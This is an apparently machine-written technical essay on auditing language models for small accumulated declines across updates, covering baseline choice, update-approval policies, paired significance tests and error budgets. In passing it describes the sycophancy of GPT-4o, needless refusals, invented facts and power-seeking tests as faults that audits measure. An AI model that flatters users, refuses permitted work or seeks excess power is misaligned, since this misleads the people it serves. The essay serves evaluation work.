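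### Measuring from one end of the chain to the other

A developer can have all the data for such a measurement and still not make it. In *Alteron*, Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad (2026) describe a tool they built to check whether a text classifier behaves as it should when the text changes slightly. For example, an extra space or a typing error shouldn't change the answer. They tested four versions of a classifier: the original, a retrained version, a smaller one trained to imitate a larger model, and a quantized one. They compared each version with the one before it, but never compared the fourth with the original. In normal use of the tool, each accepted version becomes the standard for the next.

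The tool flagged declines in 16 of the 81 step comparisons, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. In one case, retraining raised accuracy from 46% to 73% on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, so the update would have passed a gate that checked only accuracy. But among the items that both versions got right, the share that passed the extra-space test fell from 69% to 45%.

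The tool flagged nothing in five of the nine test settings, although Hossain and colleagues report declines of 2 to 5 points there. These declines might add up over three updates or might cancel out. Adding the results of the three steps wouldn't show which happened, because each comparison uses only the items that both versions answer correctly before the alteration, and these items differ from step to step. Comparing version 4 directly with version 1 would show this and would take almost no extra work, since the tool already stores each version's answers to a fixed set of items.

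### What an audit should cover

An audit that repeats the gate's tests on an older version can find losses that were too small to block any single update. An audit needs a wider set of tests to find losses that the gate never measured.

An update's subject is a poor guide for choosing those tests. Usama and Qadir had a language model judge whether each question fell within an update's stated purpose, and measured how closely each question resembled the training examples. Both methods were little better than chance at predicting which out-of-scope answers would change. For the medical and legal updates, the incumbent's confidence was a far better predictor. Answers changed 50 to 60% of the time when its confidence in two options had been nearly equal, and less than 0.5% of the time when its confidence in one had been very high.

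The core of the audit should therefore be a random sample of real user requests, including tasks that no update targeted. The auditor can add questions on which the baseline was nearly undecided, because changes will show up there first. These questions should be scored separately, since they would exaggerate the typical amount of change. Rounding differences also change the answer when a decision is close, so Kaplan's check, which compares a model with itself, is especially useful here.

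An average can also hide large changes in one group of questions. In one of Usama and Qadir's experiments, an update that altered individual facts changed only 5.3% of the out-of-scope answers on Qwen and 7.3% on Llama, but it changed about nine out of ten answers to questions about subjects similar to the edited ones. An auditor should decide in advance which groups matter, such as speakers of a particular language or patients with a particular disease, and include enough questions to score each group separately. Within each group, it helps to count newly wrong and newly right answers separately. A hospital may care a great deal about a diagnosis that the baseline got right and the current version gets wrong, even if accuracy is unchanged.

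An audit needs to test behaviour separately, because a test that only marks answers right or wrong might miss a change in style. After the update with the news rule, Qwen stopped giving short answers to factual questions that called for them, and the typical answer grew from 22 characters to 78. Tests for habits that people can name are often easy to design. To measure sycophancy, an auditor can ask each version a question, insist on a wrong answer, and count how often the version accepts it. Similar tests can cover needless refusals, invented facts and excessive length.

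Free conversation is harder to compare, because a model can give quite different replies to the same message. Usama and Qadir asked another language model to judge whether two replies had substantially the same content. When they reran an unchanged model with a different batch size, the content differed in 21% of replies for Qwen and 11% for Llama. After ordinary updates, it differed in 40 to 51%. The updates clearly had an effect, but these figures overstate it, because some replies differ even without an update. Usama and Qadir also didn't check the judge's accuracy against human opinion. A different reply isn't necessarily worse, so an auditor can use a count of differences to decide where to look, but not to establish that the model has declined.

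Some faults have no test because nobody has thought of them. To find these, an auditor can ask people to use the baseline and the current version side by side, without saying which is which, and to describe any differences they notice. Asking only which version they prefer would be risky, because users in OpenAI's A/B test, which relied largely on their preferences, seemed to like the sycophantic model. The expert testers, who were free to say that something felt off, came closer to identifying the problem. A change that developed over a year is probably also easier to notice beside the baseline than beside last month's version.

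Human comparisons are slow, and a small group of testers will miss rare faults, but testers can give the auditor something new to measure. Once they have described a fault, the auditor can write a test for it and run that test on every version the developer has kept. If the fault appears suddenly, the auditor can look for the update that caused it. If it grows a little with each version, creep is the more likely cause. The same procedure could show whether GPT-4o's sycophancy appeared in April 2025 or had been increasing through the earlier updates.

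## Which earlier version should the current model be compared with?

An audit's result depends on which earlier version the auditor compares the current model with. Suppose a model's accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, then falls to 84% over a series of updates that each lower it by less than a percentage point. The current model is less than a point worse than the version it replaced, six points worse than the best version, and four points better than the original.

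| Baseline | What a good result shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The latest version | The last update did little damage | Small losses that add up over many updates |
| The original | The model is not much worse than at release | The loss of anything gained since release |
| The best so far | The model has kept most of its gains | Faults that the best version also had |
| Every approved version | No earlier version was much better | Reversals, where the better of two versions changes over time |
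| A designated version | The model still meets a standard that people chose | Anything lost before they chose it |

Comparing the current model with the version just before it is convenient, and new proposals still rely on this. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, measures drift as the share of requests on which two consecutive versions take a different kind of action, such as answering a request instead of passing it to a human. This can reveal changes that might otherwise go unnoticed, but only within a single update. If 2% of requests change at each of 20 updates, the first and last versions could differ on anywhere from zero to 40% of requests, because later updates may reverse earlier changes or add to them. *RADE* also recommends a permanent set of test requests. A developer who stored every version's actions on that set could count how many requests the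 first and last versions handle differently.

Statistical methods, however careful, can't determine which earlier version to use for comparison. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) designed a method for approving many changes on one test set while limiting the chance of approving even one unacceptable change. The method works whether "acceptable" means better than the original or better than the last approved version. Under the first definition, an update can lose most of the model's earlier gains and still be approved, while the second requires every update to improve on the last approved version.

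### Trading one score against another

Many models have more than one important score, which makes it harder to tell whether a version is worse. Feng and colleagues, whose 2019 study introduced the Reset and Baseline policies, considered medical software that classifies patients as ill or healthy. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients that the software detects, and specificity is the share of healthy patients that it correctly clears. A developer can usually raise one at the expense of the other by changing how readily the software classifies a patient as ill.

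Their rule accepts an update if no score falls by more than its tolerance and at least one score rises. The second condition blocks versions that are slightly worse at everything. But a developer can still accept a larger drop in one score for a smaller gain in another, then do the reverse in the next update, which leaves both scores lower than they started.

Suppose the tolerance is five points, and each update gives up 2.5 points of one score to gain 1.25 points of the other:

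| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity | Acceptable compared with the previous version? | Acceptable compared with version 0? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.00% | 79.00% | – | – |
| 1 | 76.50% | 80.25% | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 77.75% | 77.75% | Yes | No |
| 3 | 75.25% | 79.00% | Yes | No |
| 4 | 76.50% | 76.50% | Yes | No |

Any two consecutive updates together lower both scores by 1.25 points. Versions 2 to 4 are still within five points of the original and fail the comparison only because they are no better at anything. An auditor who checked only the five-point tolerance would not object until version 7, when sensitivity would be 6.25 points below the original.

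### What happened in the simulations

Feng and colleagues simulated a developer who repeatedly makes this trade, with a tolerance of five points. Each run lasted 200 rounds. In every round, the developer proposed a new model, and the policy tested the candidates on newly collected data. In a second simulation of 100 rounds, the proposals improved for 15 rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The table shows the final scores, averaged over 50 runs.

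| Policy | Repeated trades: sensitivity | Repeated trades: specificity | Alternating gains and losses: both scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 78.7% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the latest version | 71.5% | 71.9% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version | 77.8% | 78.1% | 79.9% |

With repeated trades, comparing models with the latest approved version led to about ten approvals per run, and both scores fell by about seven points. The other two comparisons led to about two approvals per run and a loss of roughly one point.

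In the second simulation, comparison with the original model gave the worst results. The original was weak, so almost any later version was acceptable by comparison, and the policy approved about 43 models per run. The model in service got worse whenever the proposals did. It finished five points above the original but five points below the models chosen using the other comparisons.

Comparison with the latest version did slightly better than any other policy here. The proposals presumably rose and fell on both scores together, so a candidate from a period of decline improved on neither score and failed the second condition. Creep under this policy therefore seems to depend on trading a loss on one score for a gain on another. If a developer counts speed or cost as a score, every faster or cheaper version meets that condition, and accuracy can fall by up to the tolerance each time.

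The first simulation is close to a worst case, because every proposal in it was a bad trade. Everson-Stewart and Emerson got milder results when they simulated drug trials. They compared two rules for choosing the older drug in each new trial. One rule picked the approved drug with the highest estimated effect, and the other picked the drug that would make it easiest for a useless treatment to pass. Creep was about equally rare under both rules, because the estimates were too noisy to show which older drug would be easiest to match.

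However, the new drugs in that comparison varied around a fixed average, whereas an AI update usually starts from the current model and inherits its faults. Another of their simulations is closer to this situation because it centred the effects of new drugs slightly below the current standard, so each decline lowered the starting point for the next drug. The share of patients who could benefit also fell from trial to trial. In one setting, an ineffective drug was approved in 23% of the chains, compared with none when the average for new drugs stayed fixed.

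### Comparing with the best version so far

An auditor who wants to protect earlier gains can compare the current model with the best version so far, but that version's recorded score may be inflated by chance. If 20 versions are equally good and each measured score has an independent standard error of 0.5 points, the highest score will typically be about 0.9 points too high. Comparing the current model with that score will probably show a decline that never happened. The auditor can avoid this error by running both versions on new questions.

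Drug researchers can't easily do this, and an error in their records can last through many trials. A non-inferiority trial has no placebo group, so they may estimate a new drug's effect by adding its measured difference from the older drug to the older drug's recorded effect. In one setting that Everson-Stewart and Emerson examined closely, an ineffective drug was approved in 19 of 1,000 chains. In those chains, the first trial typically estimated the event rate on placebo at 1.93 times the rate on the drug, compared with 1.74 in the other chains and a true figure of about 1.5. Adding up the recorded changes to an AI model carries the same risk.

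When there are several scores, there may be no single best version, because one version may have the highest sensitivity and another the highest specificity. If the auditor takes the best score from each, the baseline is a combination that no version achieved. The developer therefore needs to decide in advance how much each score counts.

The best earlier version may also be bad. Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, notes that some methods keep a system's errors close to those of the best sequence of versions, but that sequence "could be arbitrarily poor". Feng's alternative lets the system decline to predict, for a fixed penalty. If the data don't change too abruptly, the policy can keep the average loss from exceeding this penalty by more than a chosen tolerance. An auditor can get some of the same protection by setting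 a minimum score as well as a baseline.

### Comparing with every approved version

Feng and colleagues designed two policies that compare a candidate with every approved version and limit the number of mistakes. Both policies count an approval as bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any version approved before it, even if it is better than the incumbent.

When a developer proposes a candidate, the first policy compares it with the oldest approved version. If the candidate passes, the policy moves on to the next oldest, and so on up to the incumbent. It stops at the first failure but can test the candidate again as new data arrive, until a waiting period ends. If models generally improve, the oldest version is the easiest to beat, so this order gives a good candidate the best chance of passing.

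Another advantage of this order is that adding more comparisons doesn't require making each test stricter. Stricter tests are usually needed when a bad candidate gets more chances to pass by luck, but here a candidate has to pass every test. To be accepted, a bad candidate must wrongly pass the first comparison it should fail, and the chance of that is no higher than the error rate of a single test, however many versions there are.

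Each new candidate still brings some risk of a bad approval, so the policy has an error budget. In the simulations, the budget was an average of at most 0.2 bad approvals in any window of 15 rounds. Testing a candidate uses up part of the budget, which the policy recovers once the test is no longer in the window. If the policy divided the budget equally among 15 candidates, it would test each at an error rate of about 1.3%, compared with 5% under the simpler policies. With an unlimited window, it would never recover any of its budget and would eventually approve almost nothing.

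The second policy uses the same tests for approval but gives the developer a larger error budget for real progress. It keeps a separate list of benchmarks, which are approved versions that have proved better than the previous benchmark, and each new one adds to the budget. The test for a new benchmark has zero tolerance, so it can't be worse than the previous one on any score. Approvals alone add nothing to the budget, because a developer could collect them by switching back and forth between two models that are each acceptable compared with the other. A second budget limits the number of false benchmarks.

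In the two simulations above, the second policy's final scores were within 0.1 points of the first policy's. The second policy did slightly better when every proposal was a large improvement, because it could find new benchmarks and gain a larger budget.

Both policies delay improvements. In another simulation, the developer retrained a model on a growing set of data for 40 rounds. Every policy that allowed updates ended with both scores at about 95 or 96%, but some took longer to get there:

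| Policy | Average specificity over the run | Average sensitivity over the run |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 92.8% | 92.2% |
| Compare with the latest version | 87.9% | 84.0% |
| Compare with every approved version | 85.8% | 82.5% |
| Never update | 68.8% | 57.4% |

Most of the delay came from requiring statistical evidence at all. Comparing with every approved version instead of only the latest, and using this policy's smaller error rate, accounted for about two more points. The stricter comparison seems worthwhile if updates are likely to make harmful tradeoffs, but not if nearly every update is good.

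The policies can fail when the ranking of models changes over time. Suppose a hospital's current model is better on average, but a candidate is better in winter. A test in January may favour the candidate, which will then do worse for most of the year. In the simulation, every candidate was worse on average than the model in service, but the candidate's scores rose when the current model's fell, and vice versa. The first policy approved an average of about 0.8 inferior models per run. Average specificity was 68.7%, compared with 71.1% if the original had stayed in place. The gap at the end was 14 points, although this depends partly on where in the cycle the run stopped. When the scores rose and fell together, the policy made almost no bad approvals. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend checking that the ranking is reasonably stable before using either policy.

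An auditor can also compare the current model with every earlier version without using the results to block updates. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compares pairs of older and newer language models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search, and counts the judgments that the older one got right and the newer one got wrong. Reverting a successful upgrade can make many more correct judgments wrong than the upgrade did, so newly wrong answers alone are not enough reason to revert.

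Comparing the current model with more earlier versions raises the chance of a false alarm. With 20 earlier versions and a 5% false alarm rate for each comparison, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64% if the comparisons were independent. The actual chance is lower because every comparison involves the current model, but an auditor should still repeat a surprising result on new questions before acting on it.

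### When to replace a designated baseline

A designated baseline lets people choose a version they know well and have good reason to trust. The original is the obvious first choice, but it becomes less useful as the model improves. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) had judge models compare the answers of 22 language models. When they used o3, the strongest model, as the common standard, it beat all the others on about 500 of the 750 questions, so those questions gave little information about how the others ranked among themselves. Very weak models also made poor standards. If the original loses to the current model on nearly every question, the comparison still shows that the current model is better, but gives little indication of whether it has declined since last year. To check for that decline, the auditor needs to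 compare the current model directly with last year's.

The original model may also become outdated. Feng trained a model to predict star ratings from Yelp reviews written in January 2008. Without updates, its average error grew from 0.85 to 1.15 stars over about ten years. A later model could easily be more accurate than the original and still be worse than the previous year's version.

Replacing a baseline after an unnoticed decline hides that decline from later audits, because they compare new versions with the lower score. Suppose the baseline scores 90%, the current model scores 88.5%, and the tolerance is two points. The model passes the audit, and the company makes it the new baseline. A later version that scores 87% will also pass, although it is three points below the old baseline. If the model loses 1.5 points every year and the company resets the baseline after each annual audit,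 the model can lose 7.5 points over five years without failing. Automatically resetting the baseline to the current version therefore has the same flaw as comparing each update with the one before it, only over longer intervals.

Makers of biological drugs have a similar problem. They test new batches against a reference sample, which eventually runs out. *Regulation of immunotherapeutic products for cancer and FDA's role in product development* warns that deriving each new reference from an earlier one risks "product drift". Every batch can meet its specification while the product moves far from the original. *The NISTmAb Reference Material 8671 lifecycle management and quality plan*, which concerns a standard antibody sample from NIST, describes a solution. The manufacturer uses a working standard for everyday tests and keeps a primary standard in reserve, against which it checks each replacement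 working standard. *Quality Controls in Ligand Binding Assays* likewise advises laboratories to keep old control samples and test them alongside new ones.

An AI developer can do this more easily because using a model doesn't wear it out. The original can serve as the primary standard for as long as the developer can run it, while a newer version serves as the working baseline. If the current model matches the working baseline but has fallen behind the original on some task, the loss probably happened before the developer adopted the working baseline.

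Stored scores can't replace the old model itself, because the model that grades the outputs may have changed since those scores were recorded. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), all five version changes in essay-grading models altered how harshly they graded, and the direction varied even within one provider's models. Drug researchers have a similar reason to return to the original evidence. *A victim of its own progress*, which discusses trials of migraine drugs, recommends basing the tolerance partly on the older drug's original trials against placebo, and not only on its latest comparison with another drug.

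The people who propose updates should not decide alone when to move the baseline, because moving it is an easy way to hide a loss. Feng and colleagues note that manufacturers have sometimes changed their products to make it harder for competitors to compare against them. *Quality changes to approved biotherapeutic product* classes replacing a primary reference standard as a "moderate" change, but checking a new batch of the standard against the approved one, under an approved protocol, as "minor". A company could similarly let its auditors choose a new working baseline under fixed rules, but require approval from someone independent of the development team before retiring the original.

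The rule for new benchmarks in Feng and colleagues' second policy is a good starting point for deciding what evidence a new baseline needs. A version should become the baseline only after it has been shown to be better than the old one on new data and no worse on any important score. Passing the release gate is not enough. Sometimes a company needs a new baseline that can't meet this standard, for instance because the old one can no longer run on current hardware. The auditor can then measure the difference while both versions still work and subtract any loss from the tolerance. If the tolerance is two points and the new baseline is 0.5 points worse, later versions may fall only another 1.5 points. To be cautious, the auditor should use the largest loss that the measurement can't rule out.

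The evidence should include separate scores for important groups of users. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) studies audits that run an updated model and the unchanged original on the same new cases to see whether the gap between two groups has grown. The gap can shrink because the model got worse for the group it had served better, so the paper recommends reporting each group's results as well as the gap.

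Comparing gaps can also make an update look less harmful than it was. Even if the original model treats two groups equally, chance will usually produce some gap in the sample, so the audit subtracts too much from the updated model's gap. In one of Ceross and Zhu's examples, with 500 cases from one group and 2,000 from the other in each period, a true increase of five points appeared as about three points on average. Averaging over ten periods made the estimate more precise but did not correct the underestimate.

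Stockfish's developers combine step comparisons with a designated baseline for their free chess program. *Creating my first test* explains that a change that simplifies the code has to pass a looser test than other changes, because simpler code is valuable in itself. The test checks whether the results fit better with a loss of 1.75 points on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength, or a gain of 0.25. A change that actually weakens the program by 0.75 points has roughly an even chance of passing one such test. A change normally has to pass two, but if 40 changes of this size passed, the program would still lose 30 points.

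The project also measures the program's overall strength in separate tests. When it compared Stockfish 18 with Stockfish 17, it found a gain of up to 46 points, so any losses from simplification were smaller than the gains from other changes. Outsiders can also use older baselines. NCM's *Dev Builds » 20251101-1036* (2025) reports on a build that played 20,000 games against Stockfish 14, while the site's most recent tests use Stockfish 15.

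Feng and colleagues suggest that human experts could carry out a comprehensive review every couple of years, with an automatic policy approving updates in between. They suggest this because their own two error-limiting policies can't keep mistakes rare indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of good updates. The review would also be a good time to decide whether to move the baseline. The experts could run the original, the current baseline and the latest version on new data, and look for faults that the usual scores don't measure. If they found a decline, they could keep the baseline unchanged until the developer had repaired the damage.

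## How small a decline can an audit detect?

With 2,000 questions, an audit can usually detect a decline of about two percentage points. The smallest detectable decline depends on how many answers differ between the baseline and the current model, because those differences are both the evidence of a decline and the source of most of the sampling error.

### The paired test

In the running example, each update lowers accuracy by 0.3 points, so ten updates take the model from 90% to 87%. A single update had a flip rate of 5%. Some answers flip back later, so assume that the flip rate between the baseline and the current model is 15%. A typical audit with 2,000 questions would then give these counts:

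| | Baseline right | Baseline wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Current model right | 1,620 | 120 |
| Current model wrong | 180 | 80 |

Only the 300 questions on which the versions differ help show which is better. If *b* is the number of newly wrong answers, *c* the number of newly right answers, and *N* the total number of questions, the loss is (*b* − *c*) / *N*. Here that is (180 − 120) / 2,000, or 3 percentage points.

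To find the standard error, give each newly wrong answer a value of 1, each newly right answer −1 and every other answer 0. The loss is the average of these values. Their variance is the average of their squares minus the square of their average. The squares are 1 for every flip and 0 otherwise, so the variance is the flip rate minus the loss squared, or 0.15 − 0.0009. The second term is small enough to ignore, which gives

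standard error ≈ √(flip rate / *N*) = √(0.15 / 2,000) ≈ 0.87 points.

If the two versions were equally accurate, each flip would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. Kübler and colleagues therefore treat the flips as coin tosses and calculate the chance of getting at least *b* heads in *b* + *c* tosses. For 180 heads in 300 tosses, the chance is about 0.0003. This is the p-value, the probability of a result at least this bad if the model had not declined. They call this the exact one-sided McNemar test. It is one-sided because it tests only for declines, and it works even when there are too few flips for the standard error formula to be reliable.

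### How much pairing helps

An auditor who treated the two scores as independent would add their variances and overestimate the standard error of their difference. In an example from Kübler and colleagues, both versions score about 50% and the flip rate is 10%. Each score has a variance of 0.25 / *N*, so the sum is 0.5 / *N*, five times the correct figure of 0.1 / *N*. The standard error is then too large by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, and the auditor would mistake some real declines for noise.

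The benefit of pairing shrinks as the versions grow apart. In the running example, treating the two versions' scores as independent overstates the error by a factor of about 1.9 for a single update, but only about 1.2 for the audit after ten updates. Pairing takes no extra work, so an auditor should still use it, but it helps an audit less than it helps a release gate.

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found that in 40 comparisons among five open models, the paired test typically needed a little under half as many questions as the unpaired one. The paired test could reliably detect every gap above five points, but none of the seven gaps of two points or less. Versions of one model usually agree more than different models do, so an audit can often detect smaller gaps with the same number of questions. Kotawala also warns that three of five common formulas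 and calculators give only half the required number of questions if the user applies the usual correction for pairing to their output.

### How many questions an audit needs

For a one-sided test with a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power, the required number of questions is

*N* ≈ 6.18 × flip rate / loss².

The constant is (1.645 + 0.842)², where 1.645 sets the false alarm rate and 0.842 sets the power. Detecting a single loss of 0.3 points takes about 34,000 questions, while detecting the accumulated loss of 3 points takes about 1,030. A loss ten times as large would by itself cut the number of questions by a factor of 100, but the flip rate has also tripled, so the number falls by a factor of only about 33.

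The next table follows the example between these two points, assuming that the flip rate rises steadily.

| Updates since the baseline | True loss | Flip rate | Questions needed for 80% power | Power with 2,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 points | 5% | 34,300 | 15% |
| 3 | 0.9 points | 8% | 6,100 | 41% |
| 5 | 1.5 points | 10% | 2,700 | 68% |
| 7 | 2.1 points | 12% | 1,700 | 86% |
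| 10 | 3.0 points | 15% | 1,030 | 97% |

A large enough test can detect very small losses. Kübler and colleagues compared Llama-3.3 70B with a version that stored its working memory of the text in 8 bits instead of 16. Over 20,282 questions, 453 answers became wrong and 395 became right, a loss of 0.29 percentage points with a p-value of 0.025. They count this as a detected decline, but the evidence is modest. They tested 13 compressed variants, so even if none had declined, the chance of at least one p-value this low would have been roughly one in four. The evidence is much stronger for a loss of 0.61 percentage points in another variant of the same model, which had a p-value of about 0.00001.

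An auditor can save money by dropping questions that are unlikely to flip. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama-3.1 8B ten times, with some randomness in its answers, on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Removing the 5,604 questions that gave the same result every time cut the test almost in half but kept 86% of the flips from one kind of compression and 89% from another. A random cut of that size would have lost nearly half of the flips.

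This shortcut is riskier for an audit than for a check of a single update, because ten updates may change answers that were stable in the baseline. The auditor can guard against this by keeping a random sample of the stable questions and giving each one more weight. The auditor also needs to adjust the score, because a loss of 4 points on the half that remains is only 2 points on the whole test if nothing changed in the other half.

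### Pooling many tasks

In an example of global degradation, the 2,000 questions form ten tasks of 200, and every task loses 3 points because 18 answers become wrong and 12 become right. Each task has a p-value of 0.18, so no task shows a statistically significant decline on its own.

Kübler and colleagues describe three ways to combine the tasks:

- The pooled test adds up all the losses and gains and treats them as one large test.
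- The max drop test takes the task with the largest loss relative to its standard error. It then simulates how large the worst loss would be by chance among that many tasks.
- Fisher's method combines the tasks' separate p-values, so that many fairly low ones can count as strong evidence together.

The table shows all three applied to the ten tasks, and to a second case in which one task's score falls by 10 points and the other scores don't change. In the second case, 25 answers became wrong and 5 became right in the damaged task, while 15 became wrong and 15 became right in each of the other tasks.

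| Pattern of loss | Pooled test | Fisher's method | Max drop test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task loses 3 points | p = 0.0003 | p = 0.025 | p = 0.86 |
| One task loses 10 points | p = 0.14 | p = 0.12 | p = 0.002 |

Kübler and colleagues found a similar ranking in simulations with up to 20 tasks. The pooled test was best when every task declined slightly, and the max drop test was best when only one task declined. Fisher's method ranked between them.

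Their real models show both patterns. When Llama-3.1 8B used the 8-bit working memory, its overall score fell by 0.79 points. Some of the six benchmarks showed no decline, but the pooled test gave a p-value of about 0.00002, much lower than the p-values from the other two methods. Another variant lost only 0.11 points overall, and the pooled test found nothing unusual. But on one set of 1,192 difficult science questions, 17 of its answers went from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right, and the max drop test gave a p-value of 0.014.

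An audit for creep should use the pooled test as its main test. It can also run the max drop test, but raising an alarm whenever any of several tests gives a p-value below 5% increases the false alarm rate. With all three tests, the rate could in theory reach 15%, although it was lower in the simulations.

### One long comparison or ten short ones

An audit that compares the current model directly with the baseline detects a cumulative decline more reliably than adding up the results of the ten update tests. If each step comparison used its own 2,000 questions, each result has a standard error of 0.5 points. Independent errors add as squares, so the sum has a standard error of √10 × 0.5, or about 1.6 points. The direct comparison has a standard error of 0.87 points with a tenth as many questions. It detects the 3-point decline about 97% of the time, while the sum detects it about 60% of the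 time.

The direct comparison has a smaller error because it ignores changes that later updates reversed. Its error depends on the 15% of questions whose result differs at the end, while that of the sum depends on the total of the ten flip rates, which is 50%. The end-to-end flip rate cannot exceed this total, because a question can differ at the end only if it flipped at least once.

If all the comparisons use the same 2,000 questions and each version's stored answers, adding up the changes at each step gives exactly the same result as comparing the first and last versions directly. Any change that is later reversed cancels out of the sum. For example, a question that goes from right to wrong to right counts as one loss and one gain in the steps, and as no change in the direct comparison. Both results would still look too favourable if the developer had used those questions to choose the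 updates, so the audit needs questions that no gate has used.

### Random answers and related questions

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* distinguishes "prediction noise", which comes from the randomness in a model's answers, from "data noise", which comes from the choice of questions. Using more questions reduces both, while collecting more answers to each question reduces only prediction noise. On HumanEval's 164 problems, the gap between a typical pair of models has to be about 11 points to be significant, or about 8 points if their results are paired by question. If the tester also averages many answers to each question, 2 to 4 points are enough.

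Miller gives a formula for planning such tests. The variance of the measured difference is

(*ω*² + *σ*₁² / *K* + *σ*₂² / *K*) / *N*,

where *ω*² is the variation between questions in the true difference, *σ*₁² and *σ*₂² are the prediction noise of the two versions, and *K* is the number of answers to each question. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer to ten reduces the smallest reliably detectable gap from about 13 points to 7.5. Beyond a certain point, more answers hardly help, because *ω*² remains.

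Repeated answers to the same question should not be counted as separate questions. An auditor who asked 100 questions 20 times each and entered all 2,000 results in the McNemar test could get a tiny p-value because the updated model happened to do worse on a few questions. Kübler and colleagues instead average the answers to each question and use a permutation test. If the two versions are equally good, the difference on each question is equally likely to favor either one. The test therefore flips the signs of the differences at random thousands of times and counts how often the resulting loss is at least as large as the observed one.

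Miller advises against turning the model's randomness off for the test unless users also get the model with it off, because the setting changes the model's behaviour. Turning it off can also increase the noise between questions, which collecting more answers to each question can't reduce. In one of Miller's examples, that noise triples.

Related questions cause a similar problem. Reading tests often ask many questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error of a score on DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage.

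When questions come in groups of equal size, the required number of questions grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of questions in each group and *r* is the correlation within a group of the differences between the two versions. If the 2,000 questions in the running example came in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1, the factor would be 1.9. The questions would be equivalent to about 1,050 independent ones, and the audit's power would fall from 97% to about 81%. Even tiny correlations matter when groups are large. Kotawala treated the 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro as groups. For one pair of models, the required number of questions rose from 432 to 13,621 because the gap between the models was concentrated in certain subjects.

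Automatic judges add further uncertainty. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that in two applications the usual standard errors were 53 to 70% too small because they ignored factors such as the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions. Using one judge for both versions removes some of this error, but another judge might still find a larger or smaller decline. An auditor can check for this by having a second judge grade a sample.

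The software library *evalci* (2026) handles these calculations, adjusting for related questions, repeated comparisons and sample size. In the full NIST report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend explicit statistical models that can also estimate how difficult each question is.

### Comparing the baseline with itself

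Comparing a model with itself, as Kaplan did, also shows how much apparent change comes from the test, so an auditor should begin by running the baseline twice. Kaplan did this for 40 model configurations, using 180 questions about whether a model would seek more power or resources than it needed. The two runs typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, as expected by chance.

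If the interval excluded zero much more often, either the stated error would be too small or something in the procedure would be favouring one run. In Kaplan's study, readings of the same unmodified model also varied by up to about 3 points between servers. An auditor looking for a 3-point decline should therefore run the baseline and the current model on the same server.

A broken test that always showed no change would also pass this check, so the auditor also needs to confirm that the test detects a known decline, such as that of a heavily compressed copy of the baseline. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) included two degraded versions whose losses were known from earlier runs. The test detected both and ranked them correctly, but the losses were about twice as large as in the earlier runs, probably because the new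 run included harder problems and used random answers. Detecting a known decline therefore helps confirm that the test works, but the size of that decline may not be accurate under other conditions.

### When audits repeat

A 5% false alarm rate applies to one audit. If a model never declines and the company audits it every month with new questions, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 46%. Reusing the same questions lowers this chance because the audits then tend to make the same errors, but for the same reason, a second alarm does little to confirm the first.

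The simplest remedy is an error budget, like the one in Feng and colleagues' policies. Dividing a total false alarm rate of 5% equally among the 12 monthly audits gives each a rate of about 0.4%. Each audit then needs about twice as many questions for the same power. In the running example, each audit would still have about an 80% chance of detecting the 3-point decline if it used 2,000 questions. If the audits have no planned end, the auditor can give each one a smaller share than the last, such as 2.5%, then 1.25%, so that the total never exceeds 5%. But later audits become less sensitive unless they use more questions.

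The problem also arises within a single audit if the auditor keeps adding questions until the result looks convincing. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true loss at one planned sample size. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes (2026)* defines a confidence sequence as a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with at least a 95% chance that *all* of them contain the true loss. The auditor can therefore check the result after every question and stop at any time. However, in Kotawala's calculations for a test of about 12,000 questions, a method of this kind needed 2.15 times as many questions as a single planned test.

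A confidence sequence for one pair of versions doesn't carry over to the next, because an update changes the true loss. The auditor can start a new sequence after each update and give it a share of the error budget. Another option is a running bet like the one in PACE, with odds that give the auditor no expected gain while the loss stays within the tolerance. The bet can continue through later updates if the auditor keeps drawing new questions, and very large accumulated winnings are then evidence that at least one version exceeded the tolerance. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models (2024)* uses betting to test whether a model's behaviour has changed by more than a chosen tolerance. It measures change in any direction, so an alarm alone would not show that the model had become worse.

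### "No decline found" and "decline below the tolerance"

With only 200 questions, the audit in the running example would miss the 3-point decline about 71% of the time. A company that accepted "no decline found" as a pass would have a reason to keep its audits small.

The auditor can instead require proof that the loss is below the tolerance, as the stricter gate did. To do this, the auditor calculates a 90% interval for the loss and checks that its upper end is below the tolerance. The upper end has a 5% chance of being below the true loss, the usual error rate for a one-sided test. The table shows some possible results with 2,000 questions, a flip rate of 15% and a tolerance of two points.

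| Measured loss | 90% interval | Decline detected? | Shown to be below 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points | −1.1 to 1.7 | No | Yes |
| 1.0 point | −0.4 to 2.4 | No | No |
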